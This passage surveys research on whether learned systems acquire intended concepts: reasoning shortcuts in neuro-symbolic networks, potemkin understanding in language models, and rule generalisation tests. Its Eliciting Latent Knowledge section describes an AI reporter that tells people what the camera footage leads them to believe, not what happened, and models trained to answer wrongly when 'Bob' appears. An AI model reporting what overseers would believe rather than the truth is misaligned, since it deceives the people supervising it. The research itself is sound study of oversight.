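Suppose the images show a 3 and an 8, and the label records only that their sum is odd. A reader that puts all its probability on 3 and 8 gives "odd" a probability of 1. So does a reader that puts it all on 5 and 0, and so does one that splits it equally between the two pairs. Since 1 is the highest possible probability, training doesn't favor any of these readers over the others. If two maps fit, any mixture of them fits too, although some systems can't represent every mixture.

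### Ten digits and one bit

The unintended concepts are easy to count for this task. Suppose the network uses the same reader for both images, so that α assigns each of the ten digits a digit from 0 to 9. Training includes all 100 pairs of digits, each labelled by whether its sum is odd.

For any digits *i* and *j*, α(*i*) + α(*j*) must be odd exactly when *i* + *j* is odd, so α must either keep the parity of both digits (whether they are odd or even) or change the parity of both. This applies to every pair, so α must keep the parity of all ten digits or change the parity of all ten. In either case each digit has five possible values, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps fit. One is the intended map. Another maps every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, and a third maps each digit to the next one up, with 9 mapped to 0.

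Labelling images of the digit 3 excludes all the maps that change parity and fixes the reading of 3, but the other nine digits still have five possible readings each, which leaves 5⁹ = 1,953,125 maps. Each further labelled digit divides the number by five. Asking for the full sum instead leaves only the intended map, because when both images show the digit *i*, the reader must satisfy α(*i*) + α(*i*) = 2*i*, so α(*i*) = *i*.

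The last column of the table gives the count if the reader must also give different digits different readings.

| What training reveals about the digits | Maps that fit | Maps that fit and keep all digits distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each sum is odd | 19,531,250 | 28,800 |
| The same, plus labels for one digit | 1,953,125 | 2,880 |
| The same, plus labels for nine digits | 5 | 1 |
| The full sum | 1 | 1 |

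There are 10¹⁰ possible maps, and the parity labels rule out all but one in 512. The labels therefore give a good deal of information about the digits, but they still leave about 19.5 million maps, far too many to identify the intended one.

### Four things that change the count

In the formula, the count depends on four things a designer can change: the rule, the combinations of concepts that occur in training, any training requirement besides correct labels, and the maps that the network's architecture allows. Marconato and colleagues tested changes to each.

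When the data were complete, the architecture strongly affected how often networks learned shortcuts. The researchers trained networks to add two digits using all 100 pairs, with each network reading the two images jointly. Such a network can take a shortcut, such as reading a 3 and an 8 as a 5 and a 6, and still get the sum right. They tested three neuro-symbolic designs: DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each label from the rules; Semantic Loss, which penalises outputs that are unlikely to satisfy the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. For each design, they collected 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss networks and all the Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made each network process the digits separately,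 none had a shortcut, as expected from the count.

A shared reader was not enough to rule out unintended concepts when training left out most of the digit pairs. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, networks again learned to add, but from only 16 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could then read even digits as odd ones, such as 4 and 8 as 9 and 3, which also add up to 12. The table shows how well the networks identified the digits with various remedies. The F1 score, here out of 100, penalises both missing a concept and applying it where it doesn't belong.

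| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Even use of concepts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Even use and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the three designs scored between 85 and 99 on the sums, so someone who looked only at the answers would have thought the networks were reading digits.

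Reconstruction requires a network to redraw each image from its concepts and a description of the handwriting, which is hard if it has merged two digits. In theory this rules out mergers but not exchanges, so there was no reason to expect it to fix MNIST-EvenOdd by itself. Encouraging the network to use its concepts evenly also discourages mergers. A few concept labels can reveal an exchange, but the network can still merge the unlabelled digits. This may be why labels and even use of concepts did so much better together than separately. The weaker results for Semantic Loss probably come from an extra neural layer between its concepts and its answers, which gives it more freedom to compensate for bad concepts.

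Changing the rule can eliminate unintended concepts without any concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on just three pairs of digits, 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. If the network learns only the sums, the intended map fits, but so does one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. If it learns only the products, 20 maps fit, because 2 appears only multiplied by 0, so it could be read as any digit, and 1 and 3 can be swapped. Only the intended map fits both the sums and the products. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0 with sums, 37.6 with products and 99.8 with both, and the other two designs also scored above 98 with both. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts but constrains them differently.

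Results on real driving data were less encouraging. Marconato and colleagues used BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam scenes in which 21 yes-or-no concepts determine which of four actions are allowed. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Training it on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Many scenes in which the car could turn left were poorly labelled, with the relevant concepts marked as absent, and every version of the system learned to report them as absent.

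### One labelled example of each concept

More recent remedies are designed to make better use of a few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train networks to satisfy the rules while taking into account how closely each input resembles a handful of labelled examples. They report that the networks learn much better concepts on digits, on a task with coloured shapes and on BDD-OIA.

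*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses one labelled image per concept. A network turns that image and slightly altered copies of it into vectors, then averages them into a prototype. The probability it assigns to each concept for a new image falls with the squared distance between the image's vector and the concept's prototype. During training, the method collects combinations of concepts that would produce the correct label and favours those that fit the prototypes. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it classified 96% of digits correctly, against 27% for an earlier method that searched the same combinations without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%.

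Prototypes work because two handwritten 3s look more like each other than like an 8. They would help less with concepts whose instances don't look much alike, such as "obstacle" on a road. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) breaks the tie differently, by making some combinations of concepts more plausible from the start. Like Blythe and colleagues' ranking of word meanings by plausibility, this helps only if the intended concepts rank above the unintended ones.

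### Counting by computer

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, released a program that counts the maps that fit. It writes a logical formula requiring every training label to come out right, and each solution of the formula is one such map. Existing software then counts the solutions, exactly for small tasks and approximately for large ones.

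In a task with three bits, the program allows the network to reorder the bits in six ways and to read each bit correctly, reversed, always as 0 or always as 1, which makes 6 × 4³ = 384 maps. When training covers every case and the label is whether all three bits are 1, only the six reorderings fit. If the label is instead whether the number of 1s is odd, 24 maps fit, since the network can also reverse any two bits. With a single training example, the odd-or-even rule leaves 192 maps. The all-1s rule leaves 48 if the example is three 1s and 336 if it is anything else. An informative example therefore rules out many more maps than a typical one, and a designer can find out which examples are informative before collecting any data.

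The suite also includes simulated traffic scenes, which Bortolotti and colleagues used to test what happens when the rules change. They trained five kinds of system under ordinary traffic rules and then allowed them to pass red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's F1 score for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The score of an ordinary neural network without explicit rules fell the most, from 0.93 to 0.47, so bad concepts in a system with rules are only one reason for such failures.

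In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask only whether any alternative to the intended map exists. Checking every swap of two concepts is not enough to settle this. Suppose three concepts stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, where 2 + 1 counts as 0. Swapping any two breaks a rule, but reading 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 0 satisfies both rules. Takemura and colleagues therefore use a solver that searches through all the maps, and prove that if it finds no alternative that gives every concept a different reading, none exists.

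They applied the solver to eight tasks from the benchmark suite. When different concepts had to have different readings, only the intended map remained in two tasks, and exactly one alternative remained in MNIST-EvenOdd. When concepts could share readings, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives in four tasks, including BDD-OIA. It took about half a second or less on each task. For the tasks without handwritten digits, they gave the solver only two to eight invented examples, so a full training set might leave fewer alternatives.

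Takemura and colleagues also tested a procedure that removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one concept at a time. Most of the digit tasks needed only one concept fixed. BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its concepts fixed, so the rules had contributed almost nothing and someone had to supply every meaning by hand.

If each label names one of ten digits, *n* labels can distinguish at most 10ⁿ maps, so singling out one of the 19,531,250 maps in the parity task requires labels for at least eight digits. It actually requires all ten, because the tenth digit still has five possible readings after the other nine are fixed. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method always finishes in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding a single shortcut can be quick, though, and is enough to show that the rules fail.

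### When the network learns the rules too

Many concept-based systems have no written rules and also learn the step from concepts to labels. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to these systems. Such a system learns a reader α and a rule β′ together, and the pair fits if β′(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in training. A pair that fits without having the intended meanings is a joint reasoning shortcut.

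There are far more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones. For a small version of the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts with the correct rule supplied and about 100,000 with a learned rule. Most of the increase comes from entries in the learned rule that are never used. If a reader labels every digit 0 or 1, the rule's entries for 7 and 4 have no effect. Counting rules that differ only in unused entries as the same rule reduces the 100,000 to about 127. In the largest version they counted, the corresponding figures were about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 4.2 million joint ones, so learning the rule still makes the problem much worse. The unused entries could start to matter if someone later corrected the reader without retraining the rule.

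Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the concepts are identifiable under certain conditions, meaning that every network that fits the data perfectly must have the intended concepts, apart from reversible renaming. Two of the conditions also applied to the original count: each input determines its true concepts, and those concepts determine the label. The third is that a network can't make a label more probable by spreading probability across combinations of concepts that lead to different labels. Under these conditions, if there are no joint shortcuts in which the reader and the rule are both deterministic, there are no joint shortcuts at all. An engineer can therefore establish identifiability by checking a finite list of deterministic cases, even though a network's probabilities can vary continuously.

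Their experiments agreed with the theorem. When the task was to give the full sum of two digits, which has no joint shortcuts if the network processes the digits separately, five systems that learned their own rules scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on the concepts. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the same systems scored at least 0.90 on the labels but between 0.07 and 0.49 on the concepts. Swapping two digits did not lower a system's concept score, because each learned concept was first matched to the true digit it fitted best. The worst systems had merged the digits, and two of the five used only about two of the ten available. Merging was common even in DeepProbLog, which scored 0.43 on the concepts although it had been given the correct rule.

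They also tested how such concepts behave in unfamiliar cases. They trained a concept bottleneck model on all digit pairs except those with an even digit followed by an odd one. One joint shortcut encodes each digit only as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracts the second value from the first. This gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two digits of the same parity, so it is correct on every training pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1.

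| What the researchers supplied in training | Label score on familiar pairs | Label score on omitted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels and the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels and all the concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Labels, the rule and all the concepts | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The researchers supplied the rule by training the second stage to give the right label for correctly read digits. This didn't help when the digit reader never read digits correctly. Concept labels fixed the reader, but the second stage could still have learned subtraction. Even with both the rule and concept labels, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the omitted pairs when the researchers tested it alone on the true digits.

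Neither reconstruction nor using the concepts evenly improved the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of an image, stopped the network from merging digits, but it still got the digits wrong.

### When the people giving the labels can be fooled

All of these counts assume that the labels are true. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a problem that arises when the labels come from people who can be deceived. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show, and it does this well by tracking what is happening in the vault. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still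 there?" People train the reporter on the answers they believe are correct after watching the footage.

The intended reporter, which Christiano and his co-authors call a direct translator, translates the predictor's knowledge into plain language. Another reporter, which they call a human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | What people answer | Translator | Simulator |
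|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | a diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief took it openly | an empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | a diamond | yes | no | yes |

If training includes only cases like the first two, both reporters fit the labels equally well, as the readers in the parity task did. If it includes cases like the third, the simulator fits better. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and the footage misleads them on ten. The translator's answers will differ from ten of the labels and the simulator's from none, so training based only on the labels will favor the simulator. More labels of the same quality will increase the simulator's advantage.

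The simulator's concept diverges from the intended one in a consistent way, because in its answers "the diamond is there" always means that a person who saw the footage would think it is there.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each, they described a situation in which the method would still favour the simulator. For example, if the predictor represents the vault in a very unfamiliar way, translating that representation might be more complicated than imitating a person. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes for promising ideas, but none solved the problem.

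Experiments have had the less demanding aim of finding out whether particular models contain knowledge that their outputs do not reflect. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels. They gave a language model statements paired with their negations, and looked for a direction in its activations along which the two probabilities in each pair added up to 1 and neither was close to one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

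In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that features other than truth can satisfy the same condition on negation equally well. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method could find a direction for what Alice thought instead of what was true. Several concepts therefore fit the logical consistency condition, just as several fit the parity labels.

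Mallen and colleagues (2023) had more success with a probe trained on correct labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. A probe trained on contexts where the models answered truthfully still found most of the right answers in contexts where they did not. It recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training. This shows that training can produce a translator in practice. But the researchers had created the errors and knew the right answers, so the experiment could not include wrong labels that everybody believed were correct.

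### Looking for inputs on which the concepts disagree

AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a different response called concept extrapolation. When people define a concept in familiar circumstances, it may have several features that always occur together. When some of those features occur without the others in new circumstances, someone has to decide which ones define the concept. Armstrong proposes that the system itself work out the possible extensions of the concept, and be cautious or ask when they conflict.

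In one of his examples, every smiling face in a set of photographs has the word "happy" written across it, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". A classifier trained to separate the two groups could learn to recognise expressions or to read the words, because both concepts fit all the labels. The two concepts give different labels to a smiling face with "sad" written across it, and a person can say at once which concept was intended.

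This suggests a check that does not require anyone to list the alternatives beforehand:

1. Train several networks that all fit the labelled data, and push them to give different answers on unlabelled data.
2. Collect the inputs on which they disagree.
3. Ask a person about those inputs, and discard the networks that get them wrong.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a similar method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses networks that share most of their layers but have separate outputs, then selects which output to keep using a small number of extra labels.

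The parity task shows how sensitive the check could be and why step 1 has to push the networks apart. Two readers drawn at random from the 19,531,250 that fit would read a given digit the same way only one time in ten, although both would always be right about parity. But training does not draw readers at random; it tends towards simple solutions, so several networks could all reduce the ten digits to two and agree with one another while all being wrong.

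BEARS, which Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024, applies the same idea to concepts in neuro-symbolic systems. It trains several readers that fit the labels and rewards them for differing, so that the combined system has low confidence in its predictions for concepts the rules do not determine. When Bortolotti and colleagues added it to one of their systems that learned its own rule, the merging of digits fell from 0.80 to 0.22 on a scale where 0 means none, and the concept score rose from 0.07 to 0.30, which is still poor. The method is better at showing which concepts need labels than at getting those concepts right.

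Disagreement is informative only if the unlabelled data include inputs on which the concepts give different answers. A reader that computes plus and one that computes quus will give the same answer to every sum until one of the numbers is large enough. The person in step 3 must also be able to tell which answer is right. This is easy for smiling faces. In the vault example, the translator and the simulator disagree exactly when someone has tampered with the camera, so a person who has seen only the footage would choose the simulator's answer and eliminate the translator. The disagreement would still be a useful warning if it prompted someone to look inside the vault.

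### What a count leaves out

To count the maps that fit, an engineer needs a list of the true concepts and a rule that connects them to the labels. The concepts must also be fine enough to separate cases that a system might treat differently. The digit count treats all 7s alike, so it leaves out a reader that recognises plain 7s but mistakes 7s with a crossbar for 1s. An engineer who thinks of this distinction can add "crossed 7" to the list, but has no procedure for finding every such distinction.

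The number of possible maps also grows quickly with the number of concepts. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts form more than two million combinations, and a network that processes the whole scene together could map each combination to any other. Practical counts therefore restrict the maps, for instance by assuming that the network processes each object separately, and they hold only for networks that satisfy the restriction.

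A network can still learn the right concepts when the count is large, because the count weights every map equally, while training favours some maps over others for reasons that the rules do not capture. A count of one guarantees the right concepts in any network that meets the assumptions and fits the data perfectly. Real networks fit their data only approximately, and may still make ordinary mistakes.

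Such a count is not currently possible for language models, because nobody has listed the concepts from which a model might build its use of "harm" or "consent", and no written rule connects those concepts to the text it produces.

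## Tests that ask a model to define and apply concepts

Nobody can list the concepts that might underlie a language model's use of a word, but anyone can ask the model what the word means and whether it applies to a particular case. Teachers examine students this way, and developers test language models on many of the same exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues identified the assumption about test-takers that such exams rely on, then tested whether it holds for language models.

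### Keystone questions and potemkins

Their framework treats a concept as a rule for sorting items. Let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each item in *X* the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of items such that

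if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, a person who gets every item in *S* right must have the correct interpretation.

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand the word in only two ways: some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem? | Is a 4-4-4 poem? |
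|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| Eight syllables in the middle | no | yes | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| A possible machine | yes | no | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The machine in the last row also rejects it, but wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on a keystone set but differs from *f*\* elsewhere. By the definition of a keystone set, no person has such an interpretation. The items the model gets wrong are called potemkins.

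An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model's understanding if the model can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do. Without that assumption, a score of 95% still predicts about 95% on more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model can use the concept in other tasks.

One of their examples concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers asked it what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

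No single meaning of "ABAB" fits all three answers, so they are incoherent. But GPT-4o might have had the right concept and made a mistake in writing the line, which it could recognise when asked directly. One poem isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Defining 32 concepts and using them

To measure how common such failures were, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that people who can clearly define a haiku generally understand what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

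When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

- Classification: decide whether something is an instance of the concept. The items included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists had labelled the biases in the posts by majority vote.
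- Generation: produce an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an example about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: change something so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. The published rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong. The table averages the seven models' error rates in each domain, without the doubling.

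| Domain | Wrong classifications | Failed generations | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of these tasks tested more than the concept. For example, a model might have to construct a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, without repeating any number in the payoff table. A model that understood zero-sum games could still fail by repeating a number. Each model also gave only one answer per concept, so its failure rate in any one domain is based on at most a dozen answers. The high error rate in classifying biases may partly reflect disagreement about what a stranger's post reveals.

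Failure rates also varied widely between models. Claude-3.5 failed 23% of the generation tasks and 29% of the edits, while Qwen2-VL failed 62% and 52%. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Disputes about the scale and the keystone

The doubling is easy to misread. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues multiplied the classification error by two to make a rate of 1 mean guessing. Critics object that this makes the errors look twice as common as they were. The scaled figure is a reasonable answer to a different question, namely how far the models had fallen from perfect performance towards guessing. Halving the generation and editing rates as well would be a mistake, since those rates are plain percentages. (The conference version also gives the overall classification rate as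 0.44, but the seven rates in the same table average 0.55.)

The choice of keystone is a more serious problem. Students often memorise definitions they can't use, so a correct definition isn't a keystone, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it may be making a mistake that people also make.

Mancoridis and colleagues responded by enlarging the keystone to include a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a model that met this requirement as understanding the concept if it also answered ten further classification questions correctly. Among models that did better than chance, the average share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra questions. They describe this improvement as modest, but the standard is demanding, since a model that independently got each question right 91% of the time would get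 all ten right only about 39% of the time.

Another objection is that people might find the tasks hard too. The researchers answered with examples of errors that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would work. Each example is persuasive, but the researchers chose them to make this point. To find out how often people fail the tasks, researchers would have to test people on them.

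The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misapply it, but weaker evidence that their misunderstandings were unlike any that people have.

### Models that judge their own examples

A model could misapply a concept because it consistently follows a slightly different one, or because its uses conflict. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often nine models contradicted themselves. They asked each model for five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts, 320 items in all. In a separate query, they showed the model each item and asked whether it was an instance. For example, a model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds, and then deny that they are one. The score is

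incoherence = 2 × (items on which the model contradicts itself) / (all items).

A score of 0 means the model's answers were always consistent, and 1 means they were consistent no more often than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so its answers were inconsistent on about 102 of its 320 items.

A second procedure covered a wider range of topics. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it then wrote and answered five related questions. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error, so that a grader that approved everything would not get a perfect score. The same model then graded the answers in separate queries. The researchers counted how often its grade differed from the expected one and doubled the result.

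| Model | Incoherence score | Disagreement when grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The two measures capture different things. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but they had two of the three lowest rates on the measure in which models grade their own answers.

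Incoherence does not account for all the errors in the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only about 2% of the examples it generated, yet it got about 24% of the classifications and 52% of the edits wrong. Its other errors could be ordinary mistakes, consistent divergences or failures to meet the extra conditions. The comparison is rough because a model may generate easy examples.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the second measure as a lower bound on potemkins. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. When an answer and its grade conflict, one of them must be mistaken. Here the answer was right, because third cousins share great-great-grandparents, as these two people do. The method misses any wrong answer that the model grades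 as correct, so the true number of errors is at least as high as the number detected.

This argument supports the raw rate but not the doubled one. The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases overall, so at least 31% of the answer-grade pairs contained an error. The published figure of 0.62 is twice that rate and measures how close the models came to grading at random. It doesn't mean that at least 62% of the pairs contained an error.

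Some disagreements may also have been unrelated to the concept. A model might write an ambiguous question, or introduce an "error" that leaves the answer correct. The graders also had instructions to reject an answer with any flaw in its reasoning, so they could reject a correct answer for a careless explanation.

### Newer models and consistent medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a broader set of self-agreement tests on ten models, most of them released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read questions from five benchmarks and named the concept behind each question. It then produced something that depended on the concept and judged what it had produced. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to answer it. In another,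 it judged whether an explanation it had deliberately made flawed was sound. The 3,951 tests covered 491 concepts.

To compare tests with different numbers of options, Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected for chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

For yes-or-no judgements, chance agreement is one half, so the score equals 1 minus the incoherence score of 2025. The models averaged 0.89 on examples they had offered as valid and 0.67 on those they had offered as invalid, which correspond to incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33. GPT-5 did well on both, scoring 0.96 and 0.91. Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44, so it contradicted itself about its invalid examples more often than expected by chance. The concepts and instructions differed from those of 2025, so the averages don't show how much models have improved. They also don't measure how often the newer models would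 fail the original classification, generation and editing tasks.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether consistency made models more reliable. They used descriptions of clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed that language models made errors. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated those errors. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' benchmark scores.

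A model that is consistently wrong about a symptom will give the same bad advice each time and approve that advice when asked to review it. This could explain why the more consistent models made more errors, but a correlation across ten models does not show that consistency caused them. A developer who chose the most consistent of these models would not have got the most reliable one.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) recommends training models so that related answers agree. This could make a model easier to work with and should lower its incoherence score. But training that rewards only agreement doesn't determine which answer should change. If a model writes 5-8-5 poems and then denies that they are haiku, it could become consistent by learning to accept them as haiku.

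### Forming a rule and applying it

Developers measure held-out accuracy by testing a model on questions it never saw in training. Barman and colleagues argue that the model's answers to these questions are only another finite sample of use, and so fit many different rules, just as past sums fit both plus and quus.

For example, they trained Lucie-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to add numbers of up to 30 digits. Its accuracy was 98.6% on new sums within that range, but 13.6% on sums with 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% with 33 or 34. The held-out score correctly measured accuracy on sums of familiar lengths, but did not predict the drop on slightly longer ones.

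Models trained on the same data can also behave differently outside the range that data covers. Barman and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers of up to 20 digits. In its ordinary form, it got none of the sums with 23 or 24 digits right. When they gave it extra information about each digit's position, it got 34.2% right, although they had not told it how to add or carry.

They recommend testing separately whether a model can form a general rule and whether it can apply one. For this they used 214 pairs of word problems, in which each pair shares a mathematical structure but has a different story and numbers. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. Each model faced three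 tests:

1. Solve the laboratory problem directly.
2. Write a formula for Janet's problem, given letters for the quantities. The right answer is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*.
3. Use that formula to solve the laboratory problem. The right answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored about the same when they solved the problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%). When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a large difference that was not visible in their direct accuracy.

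The researchers then made the numbers much larger, up to 13 digits, without changing the formulas. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in both versions, but it applied 181 of them correctly with the original numbers and only 90 with the larger ones. Llama-3.1-70B's score for applying its formulas fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. Long multiplication without a calculator is hard for people too, and someone who gets it wrong may still understand the formula.

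An experiment with simpler problems also suggested that models were better at finding numerical answers than at writing formulas. On 190 addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90.0% of the time and the right formula 64.7% of the time. The scoring exaggerated this gap because formulas that were equivalent but not identical to the expected one counted as wrong. With five worked examples in the prompt, some smaller models did better on formulas than on numbers.

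### Right answers with wrong working

Barman and colleagues also gave ten models 500 geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on a line. Each question stated the rule to use and asked for the working. The correct answer was yes for half the questions and no for the rest. When a model answered correctly, the researchers checked its working with exact arithmetic.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer with sound working |
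|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.2% | 3.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.6% | 0.0% |

OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, but guessing would get half of them right, so its score is weak evidence that it could apply the rules. Most of its correct answers also came with an error in the working or without an adequate derivation.

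Another experiment tested recursion, which means applying a rule repeatedly to its own output. The prompt described ordinary column addition: add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits, and repeat. Models had to record every step, and the experiment varied only the length of the numbers.

| Length of the numbers | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
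| 5 digits | 90% | 82% |
| 35 digits | 39% | 0% |

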